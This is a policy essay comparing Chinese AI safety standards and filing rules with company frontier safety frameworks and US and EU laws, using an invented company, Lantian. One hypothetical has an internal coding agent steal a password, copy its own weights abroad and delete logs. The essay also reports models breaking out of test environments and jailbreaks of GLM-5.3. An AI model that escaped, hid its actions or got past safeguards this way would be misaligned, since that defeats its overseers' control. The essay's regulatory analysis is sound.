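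The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. In November, Trahan proposed changing this to "floor preemption", under which states could keep laws more protective than the federal one. If Congress chose a 15-day deadline for incident reports, New York could probably keep its 72-hour deadline. A state law with stricter audits but looser reporting would be harder to compare with the federal one, and Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide which is more protective. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which makes Trahan's version more likely to pass there.

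The bill would also let the federal government issue emergency orders restricting a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). California and New York lack this power. The government would have to justify an order if the developer asked for a hearing, and violations could cost up to $10 million a day. A developer could receive an order even if it had fully complied with its own framework.

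### Two theories of regulation

Under management-based regulation, legislators require companies to study their own risks and write plans to control them, as they have in other industries such as food and chemicals. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) compares this approach with two alternatives, in which a regulator prescribes either a technology, such as a particular chimney filter, or a result, such as a limit on emissions.

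Coglianese and Lazer argue that planning requirements make most sense when regulators cannot easily measure the result and companies differ too much for one technical rule to suit them all. Frontier AI clearly meets the first condition. Nobody can observe the probability that a model will help cause a pandemic, and regulators cannot reasonably wait to count catastrophes. (Objectionable chatbot answers are much easier to count, which helps explain why China could set a 90 percent pass mark for them.) Frontier AI less clearly meets the second condition, because the few leading developers use similar methods and worry about similar dangers. However, their methods change quickly, so a detailed technical rule could be out of date within a year.

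Some evidence suggests that mandatory planning can work. Lori Bennear compared factories in American states with and without laws requiring them to plan how to reduce pollution, and found larger reductions in toxic releases where the laws applied. But those factories also had to report their releases publicly, and they could often save money by wasting fewer chemicals. An AI developer may lose money by delaying a model, and the public cannot see whether the delay prevented any harm. Coglianese and Lazer expect management-based regulation to need more government oversight when a company's interests diverge from the public's, and a race to release frontier models would probably cause such a divergence.

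The American laws also resemble "enforced self-regulation", which Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set out in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). In their model, each company writes its own rules, and a public agency approves them or sends them back if they are too weak. The company's compliance staff monitor whether it follows the rules and must tell the agency if managers overrule them. The state punishes violations of these rules as it would violations of any other law.

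California and New York adopted the parts of Ayres and Braithwaite's model in which companies write their own rules and the state punishes violations, but they left out the requirement that a regulator approve the rules. This is the main reason a weak framework can satisfy their laws. Approval would require an agency that understands frontier models well enough to reject a bad threshold. Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge that companies may write rules that help them evade the law's purpose. They also want public interest groups to have enough information and influence to keep the regulator from becoming too close to the industry. Public frameworks give these groups some of that information, but confidential reports on internal use do not.

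Ayres and Braithwaite also think regulators need a range of sanctions, from persuasion and warnings up to taking away a company's right to operate, so that companies have a reason to cooperate early. The EU's AI Office has most of these. California's attorney general can sue under SB 53 for up to $1 million per violation, but the act doesn't empower the attorney general to order a dangerous model off the market.

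## Checklists and capability thresholds applied to the same risk

GB/T 45654-2025 works as a checklist, with the same tests for every public chatbot regardless of what the underlying model can do. A company safety framework uses capability thresholds, so the company has more duties when a model is more dangerous.

Suppose Lantian, the invented company from Guangzhou, trains a much stronger model for its chatbot. As a precaution, it runs a trial in which people without laboratory training write plans for producing a dangerous pathogen. Participants with the model score more than twice as high as those with only the internet, and the biologists marking the plans think a few might work. This result is realistic, since the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that models outperform experts with doctorates at writing laboratory protocols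 in chemistry and biology and at working out why an experiment failed.

### The case under GB/T 45654

The standard did not require Lantian to run this trial. Its tests concern the content of a chatbot's answers, and its list of 31 risks does not mention biological weapons. In CSET's translation, the nearest risks are promoting terrorism or extremism, endangering national security, and endangering another person's physical or mental health, along with a catch-all for content that other laws prohibit. A conscientious company could put questions about pathogens under any of these headings, but a company that left them out would still comply.

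If Lantian does ask its model for a weapon recipe, the model will probably refuse. But a patient user could get the same help through a long series of harmless-looking laboratory questions. Under the standard, providers should refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously invite illegal content, and answer all others. A model that answers the harmless-looking questions therefore complies with the standard.

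A model could pass the refusal test without refusing any questions about terrorism. If the test's 500 forbidden questions include 20 about terrorism, the minimum for each risk, a sample of 300 will contain about 12. A model that answers those 12 and refuses the rest scores 96 percent, which is above the pass mark of 95 percent.

The trial result also changes little about what Lantian has to do next. Like every provider, it must screen what users type for illegal content, employ monitoring staff, deal promptly with safety problems found while the service is running, and reassess the model after important updates. No clause requires stronger filters, vetted users or better protection of the model's weights when a model has a dangerous ability, though help with a weapon is arguably a safety problem that Lantian would have to deal with promptly. (Lantian must separate its training systems from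 those that serve the public, but that applies to harmless models too.) If the model passes the ordinary tests, Lantian can file it without mentioning the trial. A CAC reviewer who heard about the trial could still hold up the filing, because reviewers may demand more than the standard requires.

### The case under a company framework

If Lantian adopted thresholds like those of OpenAI or Anthropic, it would have to test for this ability, using a version of the model that rarely refuses. Substantial help for novices is close to OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and to the lower of Anthropic's two weapons thresholds, so the result would trigger further duties. Before release, Lantian would need better protection against theft of the weights and classifiers that can recognize a suspicious series of questions as well as a blunt request. A later, more dangerous model would need even stronger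 safeguards.

The weak point is still that Lantian interprets its own trial. Unless the framework requires Lantian to make a positive case for safety, it could argue that the evidence is too thin and release the model with ordinary safeguards.

Strong safeguards also hinder people with legitimate requests. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the platform investigated with GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), because American models' guardrails blocked the work. Vaccine researchers could run into the same problem. The Chinese standard at least measures excessive refusal, and a similar test with legitimate biology questions would improve either approach.

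### Why pass rates suit common harms

A percentage is a good measure of harm that happens often. If a chatbot gives prejudiced answers 12 percent of the time, a sample of 1,000 answers will contain about 120 prejudiced ones, and the chatbot will fail the 90 percent test about 97 times in 100. The harm also adds up in small amounts, so halving the number of prejudiced answers roughly halves the damage.

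Suppose instead that a model gives usable help with a biological weapon once in 10,000 answers. The chance that 1,000 independent answers are all harmless is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90 percent, so testers would miss the danger about nine times in ten. If the manual and software checks used different questions, testers would see 2,000 answers and still miss it 82 percent of the time. They would need about 30,000 answers for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

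| True rate of bad answers | Expected number in 1,000 | Chance of seeing none | Usual result at a 90% pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 in 100 | 120 | Practically zero | Fail |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 0.004% | Pass |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 37% | Pass |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% | Pass |

Even if a reviewer saw the dangerous answer, the model would still pass, because 999 acceptable answers out of 1,000 is a score of 99.9 percent. The 90 percent pass mark gives every bad answer the same weight. A model with 100 bad answers passes even if one of them is a workable weapon recipe, while a model with 101 mildly prejudiced answers fails.

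At a rate of one in 10,000, a service that gives a million answers a day would produce about 100 such answers daily. Someone who wants the recipe can also automate the request, and 10,000 attempts would give them about a 63 percent chance of at least one success.

These figures assume that the testers ask a broad mixture of questions. A test for a rare danger works much better if it covers only that danger, as dangerous capability evaluations do. The same model might help with one in five skillfully written requests about pathogens, in which case at least one of 50 such requests would almost certainly succeed (the chance that all 50 fail is about 1 in 70,000).

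A regulator could also include a concentrated test in a checklist, such as requiring that 500 skilled attempts to get weapons help all fail. If they did, the regulator could only conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than about 0.6 percent of such attempts succeed. That rate may still be too high, but the result would be far better evidence than a pooled score of 92 percent.

### What a fixed list does better

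Under fixed tests, companies face the same requirements, at least on paper. Lantian and Alibaba must both reach 90 percent, and neither can exclude discrimination from its scope. Fixed tests also leave fewer judgments that staff could skew under pressure to launch.

Under company frameworks, the same trial result could lead one developer to add safeguards and another to release its model unchanged. METR notes that xAI and Magic, a smaller developer, rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, unlike most of the others, and that Nvidia and Cohere emphasize risks in particular fields of use. Comparing these frameworks takes a lot of work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses twelve of them against 65 weighted criteria borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

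However, Chinese scores are less comparable than they look because each provider writes its own question bank. A score of 92 percent at Lantian and the same score at Alibaba may reflect quite different questions. Discretion now lies with the people who write the questions and the officials who review the filing. A common, confidential question bank would remove much of that discretion, and the CAC's own testing may already partly serve as one.

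Equal treatment is also wasteful when only a few models could be dangerous. If every provider had to fund a trial like Lantian's, a small company with a weak model would pay as much as the country's leading laboratory. Thresholds let developers run cheap tests first, so that most of the cost falls on those whose models do worryingly well on them.

Lists and thresholds can work together when the state lists the risks a company must cover and the company writes the safeguards. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, but its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet California's law and the EU's Code, covers harmful manipulation. This is probably because manipulation is one of the Code's four compulsory risks.

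### Objections to thresholds

Critics complain most often about vague wording. Two honest people can disagree about whether Lantian's model gives "meaningful" help. Numbers would narrow the disagreement but not solve the whole problem. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, credits xAI with quantitative thresholds but finds that its framework does not specify how crossing one leads to safeguards. Meta defines its thresholds by the outcomes a model could cause. The reviewers thought Meta's trigger for safeguards was too high and that it was unclear who makes the decision.

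Anyone can check a model's score on a multiple-choice biology exam, but the score doesn't show whether a novice could do the laboratory work with the model's help. Lantian's trial comes closer to measuring that, but its result is much easier to dispute. A larger trial would take longer, and competitors would release their models in the meantime. No ethical experiment could settle the question completely, because that would require letting novices build a weapon.

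When people dispute whether a model has reached a capability threshold, the best response is to apply safeguards before the dispute is settled, as Anthropic did when it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached its threshold. Developers who follow this rule will sometimes add expensive safeguards to a harmless model. That is annoying, but they can remove the safeguards later, whereas the harm from releasing a dangerous model without them may be irreversible.

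The complaint that companies move a trigger as they approach it is harder to answer. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before it launched Opus 4. Zhang and colleagues report that after the company's larger revision in February 2026, METR's policy director worried that giving up "binary thresholds" could have a "frog-boiling effect", in which risk rises gradually with no clear point at which anyone has to stop.

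This is a good argument against letting a company control its own thresholds. It is a weaker argument against thresholds in general, since a standards body can change its checklist too. TC260 deleted a paragraph on biological weapons and self-copying AI between the 2024 document and the 2025 standard, which removed the warning for every provider at once. A regulator could also limit the problem by freezing the thresholds that apply to a model once its testing has begun.

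### Chinese steps toward graded duties

Chinese standard-setters have been moving away from imposing identical duties on everyone. TC260's first AI Safety Governance Framework only mentioned the idea of grading AI systems. Version 2.0 introduced a way to grade risks by an application's scenario, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use. SESEC translates the five risk levels as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. TC260 kept the same three criteria in version 3.0 and said that countermeasures should match the resulting grade.

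The intelligence criterion is the closest to a capability threshold. The other two are less helpful for Lantian's model. The usual scenarios for a general chatbot, such as homework and recipes, are not obviously dangerous. Scale is a sensible guide to misinformation or job losses, which grow with the number of users, but a single user may be enough for a biological attack.

On July 15, 2026, TC260 published a draft national standard that develops the grading further. According to China Briefing's *China’s Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026), developers or operators would classify an application by its scenario, task (such as generating content or controlling equipment), and capability and autonomy. They would then grade its risks by probability and severity. The five levels run from "low" to "extraordinarily major", and the strictest applicable level decides the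 overall grade.

The strictest-level rule avoids the averaging in GB/T 45654. If Lantian's chatbot posed a low risk in nine respects and an extraordinarily major one in the tenth, its overall grade would be extraordinarily major. But depending on how the drafters combine probability and severity, an assessor who thinks a biological attack very unlikely could give it a middle grade, however many people it might kill.

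The draft also grades applications, while the dangerous ability belongs to the underlying model. A hundred companies could build products on Lantian's model, and most would look harmless when graded by scenario and task. The appendix lists risks in five areas: cyber systems, information, the physical world, cognition and derivative effects, and ethics. Help with a weapon could fit under the physical world, but the assessor would have to think of it. Because the draft is a method for sorting applications, other documents would probably have to supply the safeguards for each grade.

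The framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025 comes much closer to covering Lantian's case. It applies directly to models and sets two lines for each danger. As a model approaches a yellow line, the developer adds protection and oversight before going further. If the model crosses a red line, the developer may have to restrict its release or stop developing it. One red line for biology is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents", which describes Lantian's trial result almost exactly.

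Zhang and colleagues explain that the framework links this line to particular tests, including WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, and LAB-Bench, which covers practical research skills. Developers are also supposed to predict a model's abilities before training it and keep monitoring it after release. Unlike a single threshold, a yellow line gives them time to prepare. But the framework is a voluntary template, and developers who adopt it would still have to decide how high a score counts as lowering a barrier.

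One Chinese company has already taken a similar, graded approach to a model's dangerous cyberattack abilities, although no standard required it. In August 2026, Z.ai limited the most sensitive hacking features of GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners and delayed releasing the model's weights. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as the reason for such a delay.

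The delay would help less in Lantian's case. Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people modify the model once the weights were public. Software companies can use the extra weeks to fix flaws that such a model finds, but nobody can prepare a population for a new pathogen that quickly.

### Putting company frameworks into the Chinese filing

Zhang and colleagues propose combining the two forms of duty. The CAC would accept a filing only if the developer had a safety framework and the model had passed tests for catastrophic risks. The framework would go into the file with the existing records on training data and monitoring. At a minimum, it would list several dangerous abilities beyond those of the current model and the safeguards the company would add if a later model reached them. The CAC could require developers to run the Shanghai AI Laboratory's test suite and report the results.

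The proposal fits into a system that Chinese officials already use for earthquakes and epidemics. The Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases:

- **Prevention and preparedness:** developers set thresholds and plan safeguards, share information about threats, and agree on channels for contacting the authorities.
- **Monitoring and early warning:** developers test models regularly and watch for suspicious requests, and owners of computing centers look for signs that an AI system is copying itself.
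- **Response and rescue:** developers report the emergency, fix the problem, and restrict or suspend access to the model.
- **Recovery and reconstruction:** investigators look for causes without assigning blame, and companies revise their policies and rehearse past incidents.

Company frameworks mostly belong to the first two phases. Zhang and colleagues compare them to building codes that prevent fires, and the later measures to fire escapes. TC260's 2025 emergency guidelines for generative AI already follow the four phases and sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. But a company can apply those levels only after an incident occurs. The proposal would have required Lantian to decide what to do about a model that helps novices with pathogens before it had such a model.

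A requirement seems necessary because voluntary promises have produced little. MiniMax, Zhipu AI and 01.AI all signed the Seoul commitments, but Zhang's group found that none of them had published a framework. Lack of a template is a poor excuse, because METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, written for a hypothetical developer, is free to use and available in Chinese.

The CAC could also send back a framework whose thresholds are too high, which California cannot do. This would be closer to Ayres and Braithwaite's idea of rules that companies write and the state approves than anything in California or New York.

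"Passing" a dangerous capability evaluation is an odd notion, however, because in a company framework a worrying result leads to more safeguards, and the company may release the model once they work. If a worrying result instead led the CAC to refuse the filing, Lantian would have a strong reason to run an easier trial. The rule should therefore treat the result as a trigger for more safeguards, and reviewers should judge those safeguards. If drafters simply added biology questions to the existing bank with a 90 percent pass mark, they would bring back the sampling problem.

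The reviewers would also need different skills. Provincial officials can tell whether a chatbot's answer about Taiwan is acceptable, but few of them could judge a protocol for growing a virus. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether companies or the state should set the thresholds, and they admit that a mixed system could combine the faults of both, with rigid official requirements and companies that report too little. They also point out that frameworks work best against foreseeable, measurable dangers. Help with biological weapons is such a danger, so it would be a good place to start.

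Official interest may be growing. In September 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that the country's AI regulator had flagged risks from loss of control and from the combination of AI and biology. Legislators could put a duty to keep a safety framework into the planned AI law. This would give the duty the firmest legal basis but could take years. TC260 could act sooner by writing a new standard, starting from the paragraph on biological weapons that it deleted in 2025 and adding a test.

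## Which AI systems and activities the rules cover

Filing in China applies to services offered to the public. So if the CAC made a safety framework part of the filing, as Zhang and colleagues propose, the new duty would cover only models that must be filed. A company safety framework applies to the developer and its models, so it can cover a model months before anyone outside the company knows about it.

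### The exemption in Article 2

The Interim Measures apply to services that use generative AI to produce text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, universities, research institutes and other organizations that develop or use the technology but do not offer such a service to the mainland public.

The Measures set no minimum size, so even a start-up with a weak model normally has to file its public chatbot. A laboratory does not have to file a model it uses only internally, even if that model is the most capable in the country.

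The exemption makes sense for content harms, because a model the public cannot use does not expose people to illegal content. It is much harder to defend for catastrophic risks, because a thief can steal a model's weights as easily before launch as after, and engineers can lose control of a model they never meant to release.

### Size thresholds and chosen risks

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, so some duties can apply before training ends. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York's RAISE Act uses the same two numbers.

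Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second in theory and 40 percent of that in practice. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, so they would reach the first number, 10²⁶ operations, in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A developer with 10,000 such chips would need more than nine months.

A fixed threshold like this becomes a worse guide to danger as algorithms become more efficient. If a model with some dangerous ability takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train this year, and algorithms become three times as efficient, a developer could train an equally dangerous model next year with about 0.7 × 10²⁶, which is below the threshold. The revenue test can also exclude a small company with a very capable model, although such a company still has to report critical safety incidents in California if it passes the computing threshold.

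The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, and it has no revenue test. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold because of its capabilities, so the Act can cover models that efficiency gains have made capable with less compute, which a fixed threshold alone would miss.

A company's own framework has a different limit, because it covers only the risks the company has chosen. Anthropic's framework has no threshold for cyberattacks. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a post by Anthropic staff, reports that the company found in spring 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview could build sophisticated attacks by itself, and at first gave access only to trusted defenders. No capability threshold in the framework required this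 restriction, so if Anthropic had released the model more widely, a law that holds a company to its own framework would have had little to enforce.

### Five situations compared

The last column assumes a developer above both American thresholds.

| Situation | Chinese filing | Company safety framework | SB 53 and RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and research | Does not apply | Applies to the chosen risks, with the strictest duties at the highest thresholds | Developer must have a framework and follow it |
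| Internal deployment | Does not apply | Varies by company and risk | Framework must cover it; the state receives confidential risk summaries |
| Sale to businesses | Applies if the service reaches the mainland public | Applies | Counts as deployment |
| Release of open weights | Applies to a public service built on the model, but not clearly to publishing the weights | Applies before release, but many safeguards stop working afterwards | Counts as deployment |
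| Service abroad | Does not apply if the mainland public has no access | Applies | No exemption for foreign users |

### Research before release

A Chinese rule of April 2026 applies to AI research at an early stage. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes the rule, in which the MIIT and nine other institutions require universities, research institutes and companies to set up AI ethics committees. The committees review projects before they go ahead, and certain high-risk projects need a second review by experts. The draft asked for committees only "where conditions permit", but the final version dropped this phrase.

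An ethics review is awkward for managing catastrophic risk. The committee considers a project at the start, when nobody knows exactly what the finished model will be able to do. The committee also belongs to the organization proposing the research, unless that organization hires an outside service center, so this part of the Chinese system relies on self-assessment much as American frameworks do. CAICT and the standards institute CESI plan to write supporting standards on risk assessment, review procedures and reviewers' skills, which could include a test for dangerous abilities.

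Chinese companies have also made commitments that apply before release. The seventeen that signed the safety commitments of December 2024 pledged "continuous testing throughout the model's lifecycle", including attempts to break the model's safeguards. Zhang and colleagues note that five more companies signed a July 2025 update, which also asks signatories to assess how people could abuse AI in "frontier fields".

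The EU's AI Act generally exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. Its Code of Practice partly fills this gap by requiring signatories to set trigger points for lighter tests, based for example on the amount of computing used so far. These points can fall during training.

### A model that escapes inside the company

Internal deployment is the hardest case for both approaches. Suppose Lantian, the invented company from Guangzhou, does not launch its next model and uses it only as a coding agent for its own engineers. One night, while working on a slow training job, the agent finds an administrator's password, copies its own weights to a rented server abroad to get more computing power, and deletes the log entries that would show this. An engineer notices three days later, before the copy has hurt anyone.

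Lantian never had to file this model or test it under GB/T 45654, because it offered no service to the public. Its ethics committee may have reviewed the project, and was the only body that a binding AI rule would have involved before the escape. Once the agent misused the password, the general Cybersecurity Law would require network operators to respond to the security incident and report it. But this duty applies only after an incident, and the authorities would learn about the intrusion, not the model's worrying abilities.

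Joint guidelines on AI agents, issued by the CAC and other bodies in May 2026, address the problem more directly. The Straits Times reports that they name "operational loss of control" as a security risk and call on developers to improve at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper behavior by agents. They also say that users should keep the final decision. All of this would have helped Lantian's engineers, but guidelines of this kind neither let a regulator delay a launch nor set a pass mark for it to enforce.

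Suppose the same thing happens at a large developer in California. SB 53 applies before any release, because the developer's framework has to cover internal use. The company broke the law if it promised constant monitoring of internal agents in its framework and then switched the monitoring off to save money, but probably not if it promised very little.

Under the reporting rules, the developer would not have to report the copied weights alone, because nobody has been hurt. It might have to report the deleted log entries, because deception that undermines monitoring can count as an incident even without an injury. An agent that copied itself openly would be less likely to trigger a report than one that hid the copying, though the copy would be just as dangerous. The result would be the same in New York.

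The EU's Code handles this better on paper. If a model copies out its own weights, the Code treats that as a serious cybersecurity breach, so the five-day reporting deadline applies. However, the Act's duties apply to models that are on the EU market or on their way to it, so a developer could argue that they don't cover a model it uses only internally.

The company frameworks differ too. Anthropic's threshold for sabotage by AI systems in sensitive positions could cover Lantian's agent. OpenAI's framework also applies to significant agents that the company uses only internally, but it has no threshold for self-replication, so the escape alone would not trigger a fixed set of safeguards.

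Something similar happened in July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during a test. If a Chinese company had been testing that model, the filing rules would not have applied to it. Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model, also got around the restrictions of a British AI Security Institute test environment in August, according to The Straits Times.

### Business customers and users abroad

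If a bank licenses Lantian's model for its own staff, Article 2 of the Interim Measures most likely exempts the arrangement, because the bank's employees are not the public. But Lantian cannot avoid filing just by letting another company run the public app. Article 22 counts companies that offer a service through a programming interface (API) as providers, and an API is how one company's software usually uses another company's model.

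Distinguishing business from public use works reasonably well for content, because a bank has its own reasons to stop a chatbot from embarrassing it, but less well for dangerous abilities. If Lantian sold an unfiled model to 500 companies with 200 users each, 100,000 people would have access to it, and one malicious employee might be enough to cause serious harm. SB 53 counts making a model available to any third party as deployment, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model, so it covers a sale to a single bank.

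China's filing requirement does not cover services offered only to users abroad. A company that ran a chatbot only for customers in Brazil would not have to file it in China, however dangerous the underlying model was. If the same company served European users, the EU's AI Act would apply wherever the company was based. Article 20 of the Interim Measures lets the CAC have a foreign service blocked in mainland China if it breaks Chinese rules.

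In July 2026, Chinese authorities discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies whether to restrict foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne. Such a restriction would do more to protect China's technological position than to protect people in China from the models.

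### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Open weights are the largest practical difference between the Chinese and American AI industries. A company that only publishes a model's weights is not obviously providing a service, so China's Interim Measures do not clearly apply to it. Most large Chinese developers also run a public chatbot, which they have to file, but that filing does not establish whether the weights are safe to publish.

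Z.ai filled this gap itself with GLM-5.3. The company introduced the model on August 14, 2026 but held back the weights because the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. It scored 84.5 on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws, up from 77.2 for its predecessor. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks, the score more than doubled, from 24.4 to 54.4. Both scores come from Z.ai's own documentation, as cited in *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026).

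The GLM-5.3 weights became public on August 28, after what IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) describes as two extra weeks of safety evaluation. The license requires a security review only for organizations that have annual revenue above $10 billion and want to offer the model as a service. This requirement seems designed more to manage competition from large cloud companies than to stop criminals.

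The delay was still more than any Chinese rule required. But its value depends on which safeguards remain after the release. ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) lists three safeguards: systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Z.ai can run the first two on its own servers. Someone who downloads the weights gets only the third, unless they choose to add the others.

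That third layer appears to be weak. Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of attempts, depending on the technique, while the same simple attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits from this comparison. But the concern about GLM-5.3's abilities has independent support. In its September 17 assessment, the U.S. government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had also called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

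American law might not have changed much. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was probably far below $500 million, in which case SB 53 would not have required it to publish a framework even if the model passed the computing threshold. (A framework would have helped only if it said what the company must do before releasing weights that it cannot take back.)

Moonshot has also responded to this danger by curbing cyber offense in its Kimi model, according to an October 2026 report in AI Safety in China. Weakening the ability itself, if a developer can manage it, gives more lasting protection than only training the model to refuse, because a user cannot talk a model into using knowledge it lacks. A skilled attacker with suitable data could still train some of the ability back in, but that takes more work than writing a clever prompt.

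Chinese officials seem willing to accept these risks for now. In August 2026, Graham Webster inferred in Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* that they did not regard the recent open releases as an unacceptable danger. The releases also benefit China by attracting investors and talent to start-ups that lack the chips to serve many users themselves, and by putting pressure on American companies' prices. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*, Beijing may introduce graded rules to balance such benefits against the security risks.

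### The export controls of October 2026

The first rules to address open weights directly came from trade officials. On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's catalog of prohibited and restricted exports. According to the commerce ministry, exporters may not transfer prohibited technologies and need a license for restricted ones. For example, the proposal would prohibit exports of AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code and restrict exports of AI-assisted discovery of security flaws. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the prohibited items also include models trained on key sensitive national data and agents that serve critical infrastructure, defense or core government work.

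The treatment of each kind of export depends on whether restricted technology leaves China:

- **Open release:** automatic licensing, which the ministry describes as close to immediate approval
- **Installing a model on a customer's servers abroad:** a license, with automatic licensing in lower-risk cases such as the developer's own foreign cloud
- **Access through an API, website or app:** no control
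- **Technology already in the public domain:** no control

If these rules had applied in August, the legality of releasing GLM-5.3 would have depended on how officials classified it. Z.ai would have received a license almost automatically if they had treated the model as a tool for discovering flaws, but the release would have been illegal if they had treated it as technology for generating malicious code. Because the same model can do both, its classification depends heavily on the technical limits in the final catalog. AI Safety in China concluded that the controls would not end open-weight releases.

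The ministry leaves API access uncontrolled, so a foreign criminal could use the most dangerous Chinese model through a website. But the developer of an online service can at least watch for misuse and cut off users, which makes this form of access the easiest to correct. The ministry's generous treatment of open release is harder to justify on safety grounds and fits better with China's diplomacy. The ministry promises still easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries joined as founders in July.

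Under a temporary rule that took effect on the day of the announcement, a company must register the transfer with the ministry before exporting a listed technology. The company decides for itself whether its technology is on the list. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open release and overseas licensing by October 22, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Registration gives the state a record of such transfers, but the ministry has not made any test of the model a condition of registering.

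### Plans to cover the whole life cycle

In November 2026, China's economic planner, the National Development and Reform Commission, announced safety standards for AI systems. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), which draws on a Bloomberg report, says the standards would cover systems from development to deployment and would probably apply to DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Officials also plan laws on data, computing power and algorithms, and regular reviews to replace outdated provisions. They have not released a text or given a date.

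Such standards would address the gap that left Lantian's coding agent uncovered, but they would need their own legal force. A filing requirement backs GB/T 45654, but none would back a recommended standard on training or internal use as long as Article 2 exempts those activities. The government could amend the Measures, write a mandatory standard or pass a law. A law would be the firmest basis because it could apply directly to developers.

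Several groups of Chinese scholars have drafted proposals for an AI law. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who led one of the drafts, wants a law that covers design, training, deployment, later changes and retirement. In an essay that AI Safety in China summarized in late 2025, Zhou also proposed a "safety valve" that would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk technologies, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. This power would apply even before a model is released, so it goes further than SB 53, which does not let California stop a developer from training a model.

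A group at Nanjing University published a much shorter, 13-page "basic law" in April 2026. It gives separate duties to developers, providers, deployers and users, so a developer could have obligations without offering any service. Its high-risk activities include those involving systems whose capacity for automated decisions or cross-border spread may cause systemic risk. It leaves most details to later regulations.

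The prospects for a general law are uncertain. The State Council announced plans for one in 2023, but the legislature's later plans were vaguer. Two articles in state media in April 2026 argued against a unified law, partly because it would be too rigid for a fast-moving technology. In August, Sun Xiaobo, a senior foreign ministry official, told a UN meeting that China was speeding up its research into broader legislation. Loss of control may not be the risk that gets a law passed. In a November 2025 safety report, published eight months before the break-in at Hugging Face, the think tank CAICT rated it a medium-to-low priority because it considered the harm very severe but unlikely in the near term.

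Standards for AI agents will probably arrive sooner. AI Safety in China reports that TC260 published a 90-page study of agent security in spring 2026. The study identifies 11 threats and proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next one to two years. The first on the list is a general security framework, and others cover testing and systems of several agents working together. Most of the study concerns everyday problems such as leaked data and unauthorized use of tools, but it also recommends limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene. The standards would cover an agent like Lantian's if the drafters applied these measures to every agent with access to sensitive systems, rather than only to agents that a company sells.

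## Who checks compliance and what follows a breach

A standard for AI agents would protect people only if someone noticed when a developer ignored it. In both China and the West, the developer runs the first tests and writes up the results. China's CAC can repeat the tests on a public chatbot and refuse its filing, but almost nobody else sees the evidence. American developers publish much more, and nonprofits, journalists and prosecutors have used what they publish against them. But SB 53 doesn't require anyone outside the company to approve a release.

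### Inside the Chinese filing

A Chinese provider can assess its own chatbot or commission an outside body to do it. Outside testers are less attached to the product, but the provider chooses and pays them, so a tester known for failing chatbots would probably lose business.

The CAC's own testing is the stronger check, but its reviewers can only judge what they can see. They would probably notice within an afternoon if the invented company Lantian wrote suspiciously easy questions about Taiwan, but they would probably never hear of a pathogen trial that Lantian left out of the file unless an employee told them.

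The public sees even less, because the CAC publishes the names of the services it has accepted but not their scores, the test questions or the reviewers' objections. Article 19 of the Interim Measures also requires officials and institutions involved in assessments to protect any trade secrets they learn. A customer comparing two filed chatbots can't tell whether one needed more attempts to pass.

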